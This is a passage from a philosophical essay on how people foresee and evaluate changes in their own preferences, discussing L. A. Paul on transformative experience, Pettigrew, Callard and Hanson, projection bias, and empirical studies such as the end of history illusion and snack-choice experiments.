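The pattern counts only if Ana knew about it at the time. Suppose her chance of being persuaded is 0.3 at every talk. If she has been to only two, there is a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance that neither persuaded her, so never having been persuaded is weak evidence that she is hard to persuade. If she has been to ten, the chance that none persuaded her is less than 0.03, so she has almost certainly seen it happen. Her surprise at being persuaded by the next talk is therefore easier to excuse after two talks than after ten. If her friend has long thought her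 easy to persuade but never said so, the friend could have predicted the change, but Ana perhaps could not.

It's easy to find patterns afterwards. Suppose Ana has heard fifty talks, ten of them about food, and three of those ten changed what she ate, while none of the others did. The rate is 0.3 for talks about food and 3/50, or 0.06, for all talks. Once she has ordered the vegetables, the narrower class looks like the obvious one to use. But if the advertised subject was "the future of the countryside", she had reason to use the wider class, and the longer menu would have been worth only 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 to her. A critic should have to choose the class using only what Ana knew before the talk, just as a defender of fixed values has to name the states before he sees what she orders.

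Whether the pattern was worth using depends on the price of acting on it as well as the effort of remembering it. If the restaurant with both dishes costs 50p more than the other, an endorser who knows about the 0.3 chance should pay the extra, since the second dish is worth £1.80 to her. If it costs £3 more, she should book the steak-only restaurant even though she knows about that chance. If Ana lacks this foresight and also books the steak-only restaurant, she will have the same disappointing dinner on three evenings in ten, and her lack of foresight will have made her no worse off.

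The last question separates neglect from honest error. Ana may have remembered the three talks that put her off her food and decided that they were no guide to tonight, because those speakers were famous and tonight's is a nervous student. If the student persuades her, she was wrong, but she used what she knew. Someone who thinks about it and puts the chance at 0.1 when it is really 0.3 has also made an honest error. Ana deserves blame if she has seen this happen several times, could have provided for it with a moment's thought and 50p, and books the steak-only restaurant again because it doesn't occur to her that tonight could be like the other nights. Being unaware doesn't excuse her, because we are blaming her for failing to recall the pattern.

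If she fails the test, she was a poor forecaster of herself. This confirms step 5 but adds no support for step 4. For example, a man who knows from experience that he picks quarrels after three glasses of wine might carelessly drink four at his sister's wedding. He should have foreseen that he would want a fight, but that doesn't mean he wanted one all along.

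## Values that cannot be appreciated in advance

People can sometimes foresee that their preferences will change and still have no idea how good life will be for them afterwards. When Pettigrew considers adopting a child, his friends' example suggests that he might come to prefer time with the child to time with friends. But he can't tell from this ranking how much he would want either, or whether he would find life as a parent better than the life he has.

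### Paul's argument about having a child

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a person without children who is deciding whether to have one by thinking about what it would be like for her. Paul argues that nobody can find this out beforehand.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, for the first time teaches someone a new flavour but rarely changes her life. Having a first child is transformative in both senses for most people.

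1. To choose by expected utility, a person needs at least a rough value for each relevant outcome.
2. The woman wants to decide by what having a child would be like for her, so the values have to measure that.
3. Having a first child is unlike anything she has experienced, so she can't know what it is like until she has one.
4. She therefore can't know what the experience would make her feel, believe and want, or how intensely.
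5. So she can't rationally put a value on having a child, not even a rough one.
6. So she can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis. She can't rationally choose to remain childless on this basis either, because that requires a comparison with the same unknown value.

Paul supports step 3 with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist, has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Until then she can't say whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. (Paul's Mary knows slightly less than Jackson's, who might be able to work out her own reaction from brain science.)

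Paul claims only that this popular way of deciding whether to have children is irrational, not that having them is. Someone could have a child to pass on her genes, for example, although Paul points out that a very good or very bad experience of parenthood might matter more to her.

Paul thinks other parents can't supply the missing value. She quotes David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite and held that no lessons, however thorough, could teach him what it tastes like. Hearing that it resembles Marmite would help only if he had tasted Marmite. Looking after a niece may teach a woman how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but it doesn't bring the hormonal changes that come with having her own child. Even if a perfect duplicate of the woman had a child and reported back, Paul doubts the duplicate could tell her what she needs to know. The woman might guess the right value, but she would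 have no good reason to rely on her guess.

The weakest step is the one from 4 to 5. Someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know what it is like, but she knows from other people that it would be bad, and probably worse than spraining an ankle. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, restates Paul's argument with this step explicit, and argues that it fails. Paul could reply that people agree about broken legs, whereas some parents feel elation when their child is born and others feel despair. That difference is real, but disagreement among people who have had an experience is normally a reason to use probabilities.

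### Putting probabilities on unknown utilities

*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) defends this way of estimating the value of an epistemically transformative experience. New experiences partly resemble familiar ones, so a person can partly know what they are like, often well enough to assign probabilities to how desirable she would find them. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* likewise holds that knowing what something is like comes in degrees, so the woman may know enough to estimate the value without the full knowledge that only experience gives.

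Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* shows how to do the calculation. A person treats uncertainty about her utilities just like uncertainty about the world:

V(A) = Σ p(S & u) × u(A & S)

Here S is a state of the world, u is a utility function she might turn out to have, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to have a child, and a childless life is worth 6 to her. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that parenthood would be worth 10 and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth 0. Parenthood has an expected value of 7, so she should have the child. The same formula applies to her steak, although she has eaten steak before.

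Paul has two answers to this. The first is that dividing an outcome into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" doesn't show how delicious or disgusting it would be, and she thinks only experience can show that. Ana's choice depends on such differences of degree. If parenthood at its best were worth 8 instead of 10, its expected value would be 5.6, and she should remain childless. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't avoid the problem. Maximin, for example, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but Ana can't apply it without knowing whether parenthood at its worst is worth more or less than 6.

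Ana could also assign probabilities to the intensities. Paul's second answer, in a note, is that we can't reasonably restrict the range of utilities and their probabilities when the choice is whether to have a child. Allowing a 1% chance that parenthood is worth −1,000 would lower its expected value for Ana from 7 to about −3, while allowing a 1% chance that it is worth 1,000 instead would raise it to about 17. With nothing to rule out such figures, the formula could recommend either choice.

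This answer seems too strong. According to UNC's *What It's Like to be a Parent*, a profile of Paul, she also warns against trusting happy parents because studies show little evidence that parents are more satisfied with life than other adults. But if such studies can cast doubt on parents' testimony, they can also cast doubt on an estimate that parenthood is enormously better or worse on average. Paul leaves open whether life satisfaction is the same as the value she has in mind, so the studies may be poor evidence. Even poor evidence narrows the range of plausible estimates a little, and Ana needs only enough evidence to judge whether the average is above 6.

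Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, still argues that the decision lacks a value for the experience. She has also objected that people who decide by statistics are not choosing authentically, since they ignore their own sense of what they want in favour of what happened to strangers. Many people would find it strange to use a survey to decide whether to have a child. But this would be a different complaint from the original one, because someone can choose inauthentically and still maximise expected utility.

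### Averaging over one's selves

Even if Ana could learn exactly how much she would value everything as a parent, she would still have to decide whether to use those utilities or her present ones. Pettigrew proposes that she assign each outcome a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves give it, and then calculate expected utility as usual.

One of Pettigrew's cases is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values self-direction almost as much as conformity, and police work offers very little self-direction. But she knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. Pettigrew supposes that police work would fit her later values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. The numbers below are invented to match this description.

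| | Aneri now | Aneri later, in that job | Average with equal weights | Average with 0.1 on now and 0.9 on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Conservation officer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights she should choose conservation, but if her later self gets nine tenths of the weight she should join the police. The recommendation changes when the later self's share passes 5/6. The facts about the two jobs stay the same, so the change depends only on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to setting them.

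One obvious method is to weigh values by how many years a person holds them. This may favor Aneri's later values, since she may spend most of her life with them, but it gives odd results for past selves. If every year counted equally, Blandine's long-held ambition to be a musician might oblige her to join her friends' band, even though she has given up music for physics.

In Pettigrew's blog post, which gives an earlier version of the proposal, the answer depends on the kind of value at stake. In one example, someone who loves Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but he knows he will have lost interest by then, so he should ignore his present enthusiasm. In another, a liberal expects to become illiberal over 20 years and can now choose the immigration policy his country will have then. He should choose a liberal policy, because he regards his future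 opinions as mistaken. A third person must choose between keeping a friendship for life and leaving for a dream job in 20 years. She prefers the job now but will come to prefer the friendship, and both preferences count in proportion to how long she holds each.

The post therefore divides utility into three parts. Enjoyment counts only when it happens, and its value depends on the utilities of the self who experiences it. The value of things people care about throughout their lives, such as friendships, depends on the utilities of the present self and every future self. Moral value depends only on the present self's opinion.

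These rules give a strange result for Ana's dinner. In the afternoon she thinks that what she eats is a matter of taste, but if the talk persuades her, she may come to think that eating steak is wrong. Her later objection would then be a moral one, and the formula leaves out future moral opinions. It therefore implies that she should order the steak in advance, unless persuasion would also make it less pleasant to eat. That may be right if she expects the speaker to corrupt her, but it is hard to accept if she expects him to teach her something.

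Any average also needs a common scale. Aneri's later self gives police work 9, but utility scales are partly arbitrary, so we could double all of that self's numbers and still describe the same preferences. Police work would then average (3 + 18)/2 = 10.5 with equal weights and rank above conservation. Aneri's choices as a police officer could not show whether 9 or 18 is the right number to compare with her present 3.

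Pettigrew considers several ways to fix the scale. The zero-one rule assigns 0 to the worst outcome for each of a person's selves and 1 to the best. This assumes that all the selves care equally strongly, so it misdescribes someone who has grown calmer about everything. Another approach is to find outcomes whose value stays the same through the change. Two are enough to fix the scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to mark a thermometer.

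In Ana's table, vegetables are worth 6 in both rows, which gives one fixed point. Suppose going hungry is worth −2 in both rows as well. If persuaded Ana is indifferent between a steak and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of vegetables and a 3/4 chance of hunger, the steak is worth 1/4 × 6 + 3/4 × (−2) = 0 to her. But we can't tell from her choices whether hunger is exactly as bad for her after the talk as before, so we have to assume that it is. That seems reasonable after a talk about cattle, but much less so for someone whose core preferences have been replaced, which is the case where we most need the average.

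### Working towards a value

Paul's prospective parent has to evaluate a new life before she enters it. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who enter a new life gradually. She discusses her account with the economist Robin Hanson in *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast they host together. She uses "aspiration" to mean working over time to acquire a new value that one wants for its own sake. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it will make her healthier is not aspiring, since she already values health. Nor is someone who works hard for money she already wants.

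Callard's example is a person learning to appreciate classical music, who suspects that there is something good in it but can't yet hear what. He tries to attend to whatever makes the music good, rather than just playing it and waiting to see if he likes it. Callard says such a person is guided by an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good" (quoted in Ammann 2023, *1. Premise one*), and calls reasons based on this partial grasp proleptic reasons.

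An aspirant usually can't say clearly what she is aiming at. When Callard first wanted to be philosophical, she thought it meant being better at debate and able to quote many philosophers. She discovered how much more it involved only as she went on.

This partly answers Paul. Before her first concert, a person doesn't need to know what loving music would be worth. She needs only a reason to go, and she can then decide about the next concert with a slightly better grasp of what she is after. This answer works less well for having a child. A prospective parent can spend time with children and try to see what parents see in them, but on Paul's account she would still be far from knowing what having her own child is like. She also can't reverse the decision after a month, as she could stop going to concerts.

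Hanson doubts that aspiration requires any change in fundamental values. In the usual framework of decision theory, he says, each possible state has a fixed value, and learning only eliminates states. On this view, someone who goes to Paris and falls in love with it has learned that he is in one of the states where he likes Paris. Callard compares this to saying, after a geometry lesson, that you have learned you were always the sort of person who believed the theorem. Hanson replies that the theorem is true in every possible world, and that on a possible-worlds analysis you are defective if you haven't worked it out.

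The exchange shows why people whose values are a fixed function of states can be surprised by their own preferences without being defective. Hanson uses "defective" for someone who doesn't know a truth that holds in every possible world, and whether he likes Paris differs from one world to another. On his analysis, a person who discovers that she likes Paris has received new evidence, and she was no more defective beforehand than someone who hadn't yet heard the weather forecast. Her surprise would be a defect only if she had to know the whole table of states already.

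### Starting a process and appreciating a value

Hanson and Callard returned to the subject in December 2025. In *Can We Change Values?* (2025), Hanson argues that people acquire most of their beliefs and values hastily, so they should be ready to revise both. We can test beliefs against evidence, and he suggests testing values by checking whether a person's choices are consistent over time. Someone could reply that her values depend on context, so she may want the blue pen today and the red pen tomorrow. Hanson remarks that if she takes this far enough, we can no longer criticise her values as inconsistent.

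This is awkward for anyone who defends both the diagnosis and the criticism in the argument for fixed values. If there is no limit on how Ana's values can vary with her state, her past orders give her no basis for predicting the next one, and there is no pattern she can be blamed for ignoring. So the criticism requires her values to follow some pattern, which complete context-dependence rules out.

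Hanson and Callard mainly disagree about which changes of value are a person's own doing. Hanson holds that if someone starts or stops a process because she anticipates its effect on her values, she is using it to change them. If she knows that films change her values, she changes them by choosing to watch films. Callard replies that she could choose to die, which would remove all her values, but that wouldn't be a way of revising them. She says the same about a pill that altered beliefs. In her view, a person changes her own values only when she tries to appreciate something more fully for the value it has.

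Hanson offers a case between these. Someone thinks through the consequences of a value she holds, finds them horrific and pulls back from the value. Callard replies that people consider consequences all the time, so this isn't a further activity to take up. This reply is unconvincing, since a person can do something every day and it can still be her own doing. Hanson points out that people may also be aspiring all the time.

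An example illustrates Callard's distinction. Ana could take a pill that makes steak permanently disgusting to her, or she could spend a month on a farm, trying to understand what the animals' lives are like and whether they should matter to her. She would start either process on purpose, expecting to give up steak. Both would change her values by Hanson's criterion, which seems right if we want to know whether she is responsible for the result. But if she took the pill, she could explain the change only by saying that she took it, whereas after the month on the farm she could explain what she now sees in animals that she had missed.

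Callard's distinction depends on there being something in animals or music for a person to appreciate, and Pettigrew doubts that there are enough facts about value for every case. An aspirant may also talk herself into a value. Callard admits that people do this in love, when they badly want to be attracted to someone, and that it can become pathological. While Ana is still on the farm, she may not be able to tell whether she is seeing more or only trying hard to.

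### Neither a hidden value nor a mistake

Suppose Ana decides to have a child. She has learned from her friends' lives that she will probably come to care less about her work, so she has foreseen the new ranking. She has no idea whether to trust a mother's view of her career, so she doesn't endorse the ranking, but she also doesn't reject it the way Fernando rejects his later wish to keep his money from charity. Once the child arrives, her feelings are much stronger than she imagined.

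Before the birth, Ana could only rank the items in the table's row for being a parent. She had no numbers of her own to put there. A defender of fixed values can say that she valued parenthood this much all along, in the state of being a parent. But we would have to copy that strength of feeling from the later Ana into a table for the earlier one, who could not have consulted it when she made her choice.

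Ammann objects to the idea of hidden values because people's values could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. If both paths were open to him, he did not already hold the view he ended up with. The objection doesn't refute the table, which can have a row for each path. But if the child's hidden values include both pacifism and its rejection, we learn nothing about what he cares about now by calling one of them his real value.

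A mistake is equally hard to find. If Paul is right, Ana could not have known how strongly she would feel. If Paul's critics are right, she could have given strong feelings a reasonable probability, but she may have done so and still been surprised. Hanson himself says that parents come to love their children in ways they could not have anticipated, and he doesn't blame them for it. He also says in the same conversation that people's values do change.

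The same attitude is possible on a smaller scale at dinner. If Ana defers to her persuaded self to degree d, having vegetables on the menu is worth −1.2 + 3d to her, which is −1.2 for the non-endorser (d = 0) and 1.8 for the endorser (d = 1). If she has no view about how far to defer, every value between these is open to her, and she may turn down both an offer to add the vegetables and an offer to remove them. Someone who valued the vegetables at zero would also turn down both offers if each cost a little money. But a penny's reward for accepting either offer would persuade that person, whereas Ana might still not know what to do.

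## Measuring how well people predict their own preferences

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how far people misjudge what they will want. To do this, they need a number for the size of the error, and Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, supply one. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so their forecasts stay too close to what they want now. This is projection bias, and its simplest form is

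predicted u(x, s) = (1 − a) × u(x, s) + a × u(x, s′)

Here s′ is the state a person is in now, s is the state she will be in later, and u(x, s) is how much she will actually want x then. The number a ranges from 0, if she predicts perfectly, to 1, if she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose Ana endorses both rows of her table, and her a is 0.5. A steak is worth 10 to her in the afternoon and will be worth 0 if the talk persuades her. She predicts that, if she is persuaded, it will be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The vegetables are worth 6 in both states, so she predicts their value correctly. She therefore expects the vegetables to be worth only 1 more than the steak if she is persuaded, and will pay 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to keep the vegetables on the menu.

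| a | Predicted value of steak if persuaded | Price she will pay for vegetables on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

At 0.6 and above, she does not expect to prefer vegetables even if the talk persuades her, so she pays nothing. Her booking then matches that of someone who expects no change at all, although at 0.6 she correctly foresees that steak will lose some of its appeal.

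The formula shows that state-dependent values and failures of anticipation are compatible explanations. The function u covers every state and never changes, as the argument for fixed values requires, while a measures how badly a person in one state predicts what u assigns in other states. Stigler and Becker's heroin user, who foresees what the drug will do to him, has an a of 0. Someone with the same function and a higher a might start taking the drug because he underestimates how much he will crave it. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who takes up smoking, plans to stop when she graduates, and finds that she is addicted. They are willing to call this a change of tastes, even though they represent it with a single function.

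They also admit that one number is too simple. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting both cravings, and that hungry people predict fullness exactly as well as full people predict hunger. No value of a between 0 and 1 fits someone who is wrong about the direction in which their preferences will change. The one example they know of is noise, which people expect to get used to but often find more and more irritating.

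### Why a low price is ambiguous

Ana's price of 0.3 has at least two other explanations. She might know that steak will be worth 0 to her if she is persuaded, but defer to her persuaded self only halfway. Vegetables on the menu are then worth −1.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her, by the earlier formula for partial deference. Or she might predict the value of steak correctly and defer completely, but put the chance of persuasion at 0.05, which also gives 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

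Asking people for forecasts as well as prices would distinguish these cases. The Ana with projection bias predicts that steak will be worth 5 to her once she is persuaded. The other two predict 0 but give different probabilities of being persuaded. Only the half-deferring Ana is not mistaken about herself, and experiments that record only choices can't distinguish her from someone with projection bias unless we have some other reason to think that people want their later selves to have what those selves will prefer.

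Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein asked for forecasts directly in an experiment with coffee mugs. They gave mugs to some subjects, who asked an average of $6.37 to sell them. Subjects without mugs would pay only $1.85 on average. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two real prices, as the formula predicts, and imply an a of about 0.46 for the sellers and 0.44 for the buyers.

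These subjects were predicting other people's behavior, so the result is evidence about self-knowledge only if they predicted by imagining themselves in the other group. In a related experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, subjects predicted what price they themselves would ask for a mug if they owned one. When they later got the mug, they asked for significantly more than they had predicted.

People make similar errors when far more is at stake. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life in a year's time, then rated it when the year was over. Quality of life was lower than predicted for those who had received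 a kidney and higher than predicted for those who had not. When healthy people are asked to think carefully about how patients adapt, their predictions sometimes move closer to what patients report, so careful thought can correct at least part of the error.

### Choosing snacks a week ahead

The cleanest evidence concerns hunger. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 people at work in Amsterdam, in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university, to choose a free snack that they would receive in a week. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). Half the participants chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some were told they would receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon, which made four groups of 50.

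| Percentage choosing an unhealthy snack in advance | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78 | 42 |
| Full when choosing | 56 | 26 |

(The researchers' counts of who later switched imply 54 and 44 in place of 56 and 42, a difference of one person in each group.)

People allowed for their future hunger, because each row falls from left to right, but their present hunger also affected their choices. Among those who would be full when the snack came, 42% of people who chose while hungry asked for an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of people who chose while full. If the two groups whose state stayed the same show what people want when hungry and when full, those who went from hungry to full missed about three tenths of the adjustment they needed to make, since (42 − 26)/(78 − 26) is 0.31. Those who went from full to hungry missed about four tenths. These fractions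 are based on shares of people, not utilities, so they aren't estimates of a, but they show that the error was substantial even for a change that everyone goes through daily.

A week later the experimenters came back and let everyone choose again. About half had asked for an unhealthy snack in advance, but about five in six took one on the day. Roughly seven in ten of those who had planned to eat fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, and hardly anyone switched the other way.

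Read and van Leeuwen don't think these broken plans are evidence that people can't predict their own preferences. People who chose while hungry for a time when they would be hungry could tell what they would want by noticing what they wanted at that moment, and they broke their plans too. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. He knows how strong the craving is, because he has it now, but he demands self-control of his later self that he won't demand of his present one. He is closer to Fernando than to someone who lacks foresight. Read and van Leeuwen therefore measure the failure of prediction only by comparing advance choices with other advance choices.

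Even that comparison depends on an assumption about which preferences people endorse. A hungry office worker might choose chocolate for next week because she wants her later self to eat what she wants now, even if that self would prefer something else. Nobody would take this explanation seriously for snacks, because hardly anyone thinks people judge chocolate better when they are hungry than after lunch. But a similar explanation is quite plausible for Ana. If she orders steak before the talk, she may be failing to imagine how she will feel afterward, or she may distrust the person she will be after hearing the speaker. So we could not use the design that works for hunger, by itself, to find out why people ignore the prospect of persuasion.

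### Ordering coats in cold weather

Projection bias also implies mistakes in shopping. Suppose a woman would wear a coat 100 times, and wearing it is worth £2 to her on an average day. It costs £250, so she shouldn't buy it. But today is bitterly cold, and wearing it would be worth £4. If her a is 0.5, she predicts an average of £3 a day, values the coat at £300 and orders it. When it arrives, the weather is mild, and wearing it would be worth only £1. She now predicts an average of £1.50 a day, values the coat at £150 and sends it back, though she has learned nothing new about it.

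Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this pattern in a retailer's records of orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the customer is 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. The effect is modest, but the customers were spending their own money and didn't know anyone was studying them.

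Buchheim and Kolaska's study of advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema points out other possible explanations. People may expect current conditions to continue, or may notice different things about their options depending on when they choose. A shopper in a cold spell may wrongly expect a cold winter while knowing exactly how much she would want a coat in any given weather. Her error would be about the weather rather than herself. Whether people misjudge their future state or its effect on their tastes matters a great deal for a claim about self-knowledge, though Loewenstein and colleagues say it makes little difference for their purposes.

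Loewenstein and colleagues show that when people have several chances to buy something and returning it is difficult, projection bias leads them on average to buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make them buy. Arguments can lead to a similar error. If Ana is offered a year's subscription to a vegetable box as she leaves a moving talk, she may overestimate how much she will want it in March.

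### Expecting values to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson's *The End of History Illusion* (2013) is the best-known study of whether people foresee changes in their values. The researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show and asked them how important they considered each of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared predictions with reports about the same decade of life, for example by matching 30-year-olds looking forward with 40-year-olds looking back.

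At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller for older people, but those over 50 still showed it. Similar gaps appeared for personality, in a sample of 7,519, and for favourite music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friends, in a sample of 7,130. The researchers concluded that people of all ages think they have recently become the person they will remain.

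In a smaller study of 170 people, some named their current favourite band and said they would pay an average of $129 now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years before and said they would pay an average of $80 to see it in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues attribute the 61% difference to the illusion. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that people looking back know things that people looking forward can't. For example, their old favourite band may have made some bad albums since then, or they may have already seen it play many times.

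Jarrett also complains that nobody followed the same people over time, so the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to address this for personality with a separate survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They used a measure of similarity on which a higher number means less change. The Americans' two tests scored 0.52. Among their own participants, remembered and present personality scored 0.51, while predicted and present personality scored 0.65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. Quoidbach and colleagues did not run this check for values.

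The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more serious objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He is sure he will change by 15 points over the next decade, but thinks he is as likely to become more outgoing as less. His best single prediction is (35 + 65)/2 = 50, which looks as if he expects no change. In ten years he will report a change of 15. He has correctly predicted the amount of change, yet the study would count him as showing the illusion. According to the same article, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data and found that the effect largely disappeared, although only some of the data allowed a proper reanalysis.

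Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten, and predictions were again lower than reports. This question is better because nobody has to name a direction of change. But people may answer it by picturing their most likely future self and judging how different it looks, in which case the same problem arises.

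The questions about favourite music and food have the same difficulty, even though someone can answer "different" without knowing what her next favourite will be. Suppose each of a woman's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. Her best answer to "same or different?" is "same" for each one, so she predicts no changes, but on average two will occur. The same thing would happen if we asked Ana before each of ten talks what she would order afterwards. If each talk has a 30% chance of persuading her, her best answer is always "steak", and she would be wrong about three times. Researchers have to ask for the chance of a change if they want to know whether someone has underestimated it.

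### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) ran the kind of study Jarrett had asked for. They followed 155 American college students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. At the start, participants rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original ratings.

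On average, participants predicted less change than they later remembered, as in the earlier study, but the difference was small. Their predictions fell much further short of the change that actually occurred, and they also remembered less change than had occurred. Memory was therefore inaccurate, at least in these samples, so the gap between predictions and memories understated the error in the predictions.

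Ellenberg's objection applies to this comparison as well, because people again have to give a single prediction for a range of possibilities. There is also a simpler objection. If people's ratings vary randomly from one day to the next, two ratings will differ even when the person hasn't changed, and no sensible person would predict that difference. The exception to the general pattern was a ten-question personality test, which was also more stable over two weeks than the five-question version. This is only one measure, but it is what we would expect if part of the apparent change was noise.

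Neither objection can explain another result from Molouki and colleagues. They also recorded the direction of change, counting an increase in a trait or value as an improvement because a separate group of people had mostly said they would welcome increases. On the personality measure in the one-year study, students predicted an average improvement of about 5.7 points but improved by only about 0.3. The 78 students who declined did so by an average of 12.25 points, after predicting an improvement of 3.62. The other 77 improved by 13.07, after predicting 7.73. The pattern for values was similar. If the students had simply been unable to tell whether they would go up or down, they should have predicted no net change, and their errors should have balanced across the group.

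These students did expect to change, but mainly in ways they would welcome. People seem to find it easier to foresee changes they would endorse than the other changes covered by Ana's four possible explanations. If this holds for arguments, Ana will more readily imagine a wise speaker teaching her something than a showman manipulating her. And the people with the best reason to take precautions, as Fernando and the Russian nobleman did, will often not see the need.

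### Predicting the effect of an argument

None of these studies measured people's predictions of how an argument would affect them. The experiments with snacks and mugs and the records of coat orders concern appetite, ownership and the weather. The studies of values concern gradual change over months or years, whatever its causes. Applying an a of about 0.45 from coffee mugs to Ana's dinner would be rash.

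There are reasons to expect a different figure for arguments than for hunger. Everyone has been hungry thousands of times, whereas Ana may have heard only a few arguments that changed what she ate. But she can sometimes anticipate an argument by thinking about the subject, whereas people can't make themselves hungry at will. The experiment is harder to run with arguments, because researchers can remind a full person what hunger is like without making her hungry, but they can't let Ana judge an argument without giving it to her.

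One reasonable design would be to tell several hundred people only the topic and speaker of a talk. A random half would state the chance that the talk would persuade them and how much they would then want each dish. They would also say what they wanted themselves to eat in that case, since Fernando would answer these two questions differently. The other half would hear the talk without making predictions, and then say how much they wanted each dish. Comparing the first half's forecasts with the second half's reactions would show whether people in general underestimate the talk's effect. Because the forecasts and reactions would come from different people, nobody's forecast could influence her own reaction, but the comparison couldn't show whether any particular person had predicted herself well.

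### How much a forecast should move

Another way to test someone is to ask for the same forecast repeatedly and see how it changes. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the fact that a rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain. If her forecast swings back and forth and she ends up as unsure as she began, she is probably not updating rationally.

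Let p be the probability she gives to an event now and q the probability she gives it later. The movement in her forecast is (q − p)². Her uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

1. By reflection, the average of her possible later probabilities is p. So the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p².
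2. Her uncertainty falls from p − p² to q − q². The average fall is p − p² minus the average of q, plus the average of q².
3. The average of q is p, so those two terms cancel. What remains is the average of q² minus p², the same as in step 1.

If she makes several forecasts, the movements add up and so do the falls, so the equality holds for a whole day.

Suppose that in the morning Ana gives a probability of 0.3 to ordering vegetables tonight. Her uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Once she has ordered, it is zero, so her total movement over the day should average 0.21. If she makes no further forecasts, there is a 0.3 chance that her probability jumps from 0.3 to 1, a movement of 0.49, and a 0.7 chance that it drops to 0, a movement of 0.09. The average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

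Now suppose we ask her throughout the day.

| Time | Chance she gives to ordering vegetables | Movement since the last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.3 | |
| Noon, after seeing a poster for the talk | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Three o'clock, after smelling a barbecue | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Five o'clock, after reading about the speaker | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Dinner, when she orders steak | 0 | 0.36 |

The total is 0.93, more than four times what it should be on average. If her forecasts produce a similar total on each of a hundred evenings, bad luck is no longer a credible explanation, and she is reacting too strongly to posters and barbecues.

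*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people react the same way to evidence about themselves, Ana's forecast should move too much during the day and too little when she hears a very powerful speaker.

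The test can also detect a wrong starting probability. Suppose Ana says every morning that she has a 0.1 probability of ordering vegetables that evening, but she orders them on 30% of evenings. Her movement averages 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ahn and Sarver's axioms for menu choice couldn't detect this mistake, but this test can because Ana states her probabilities.

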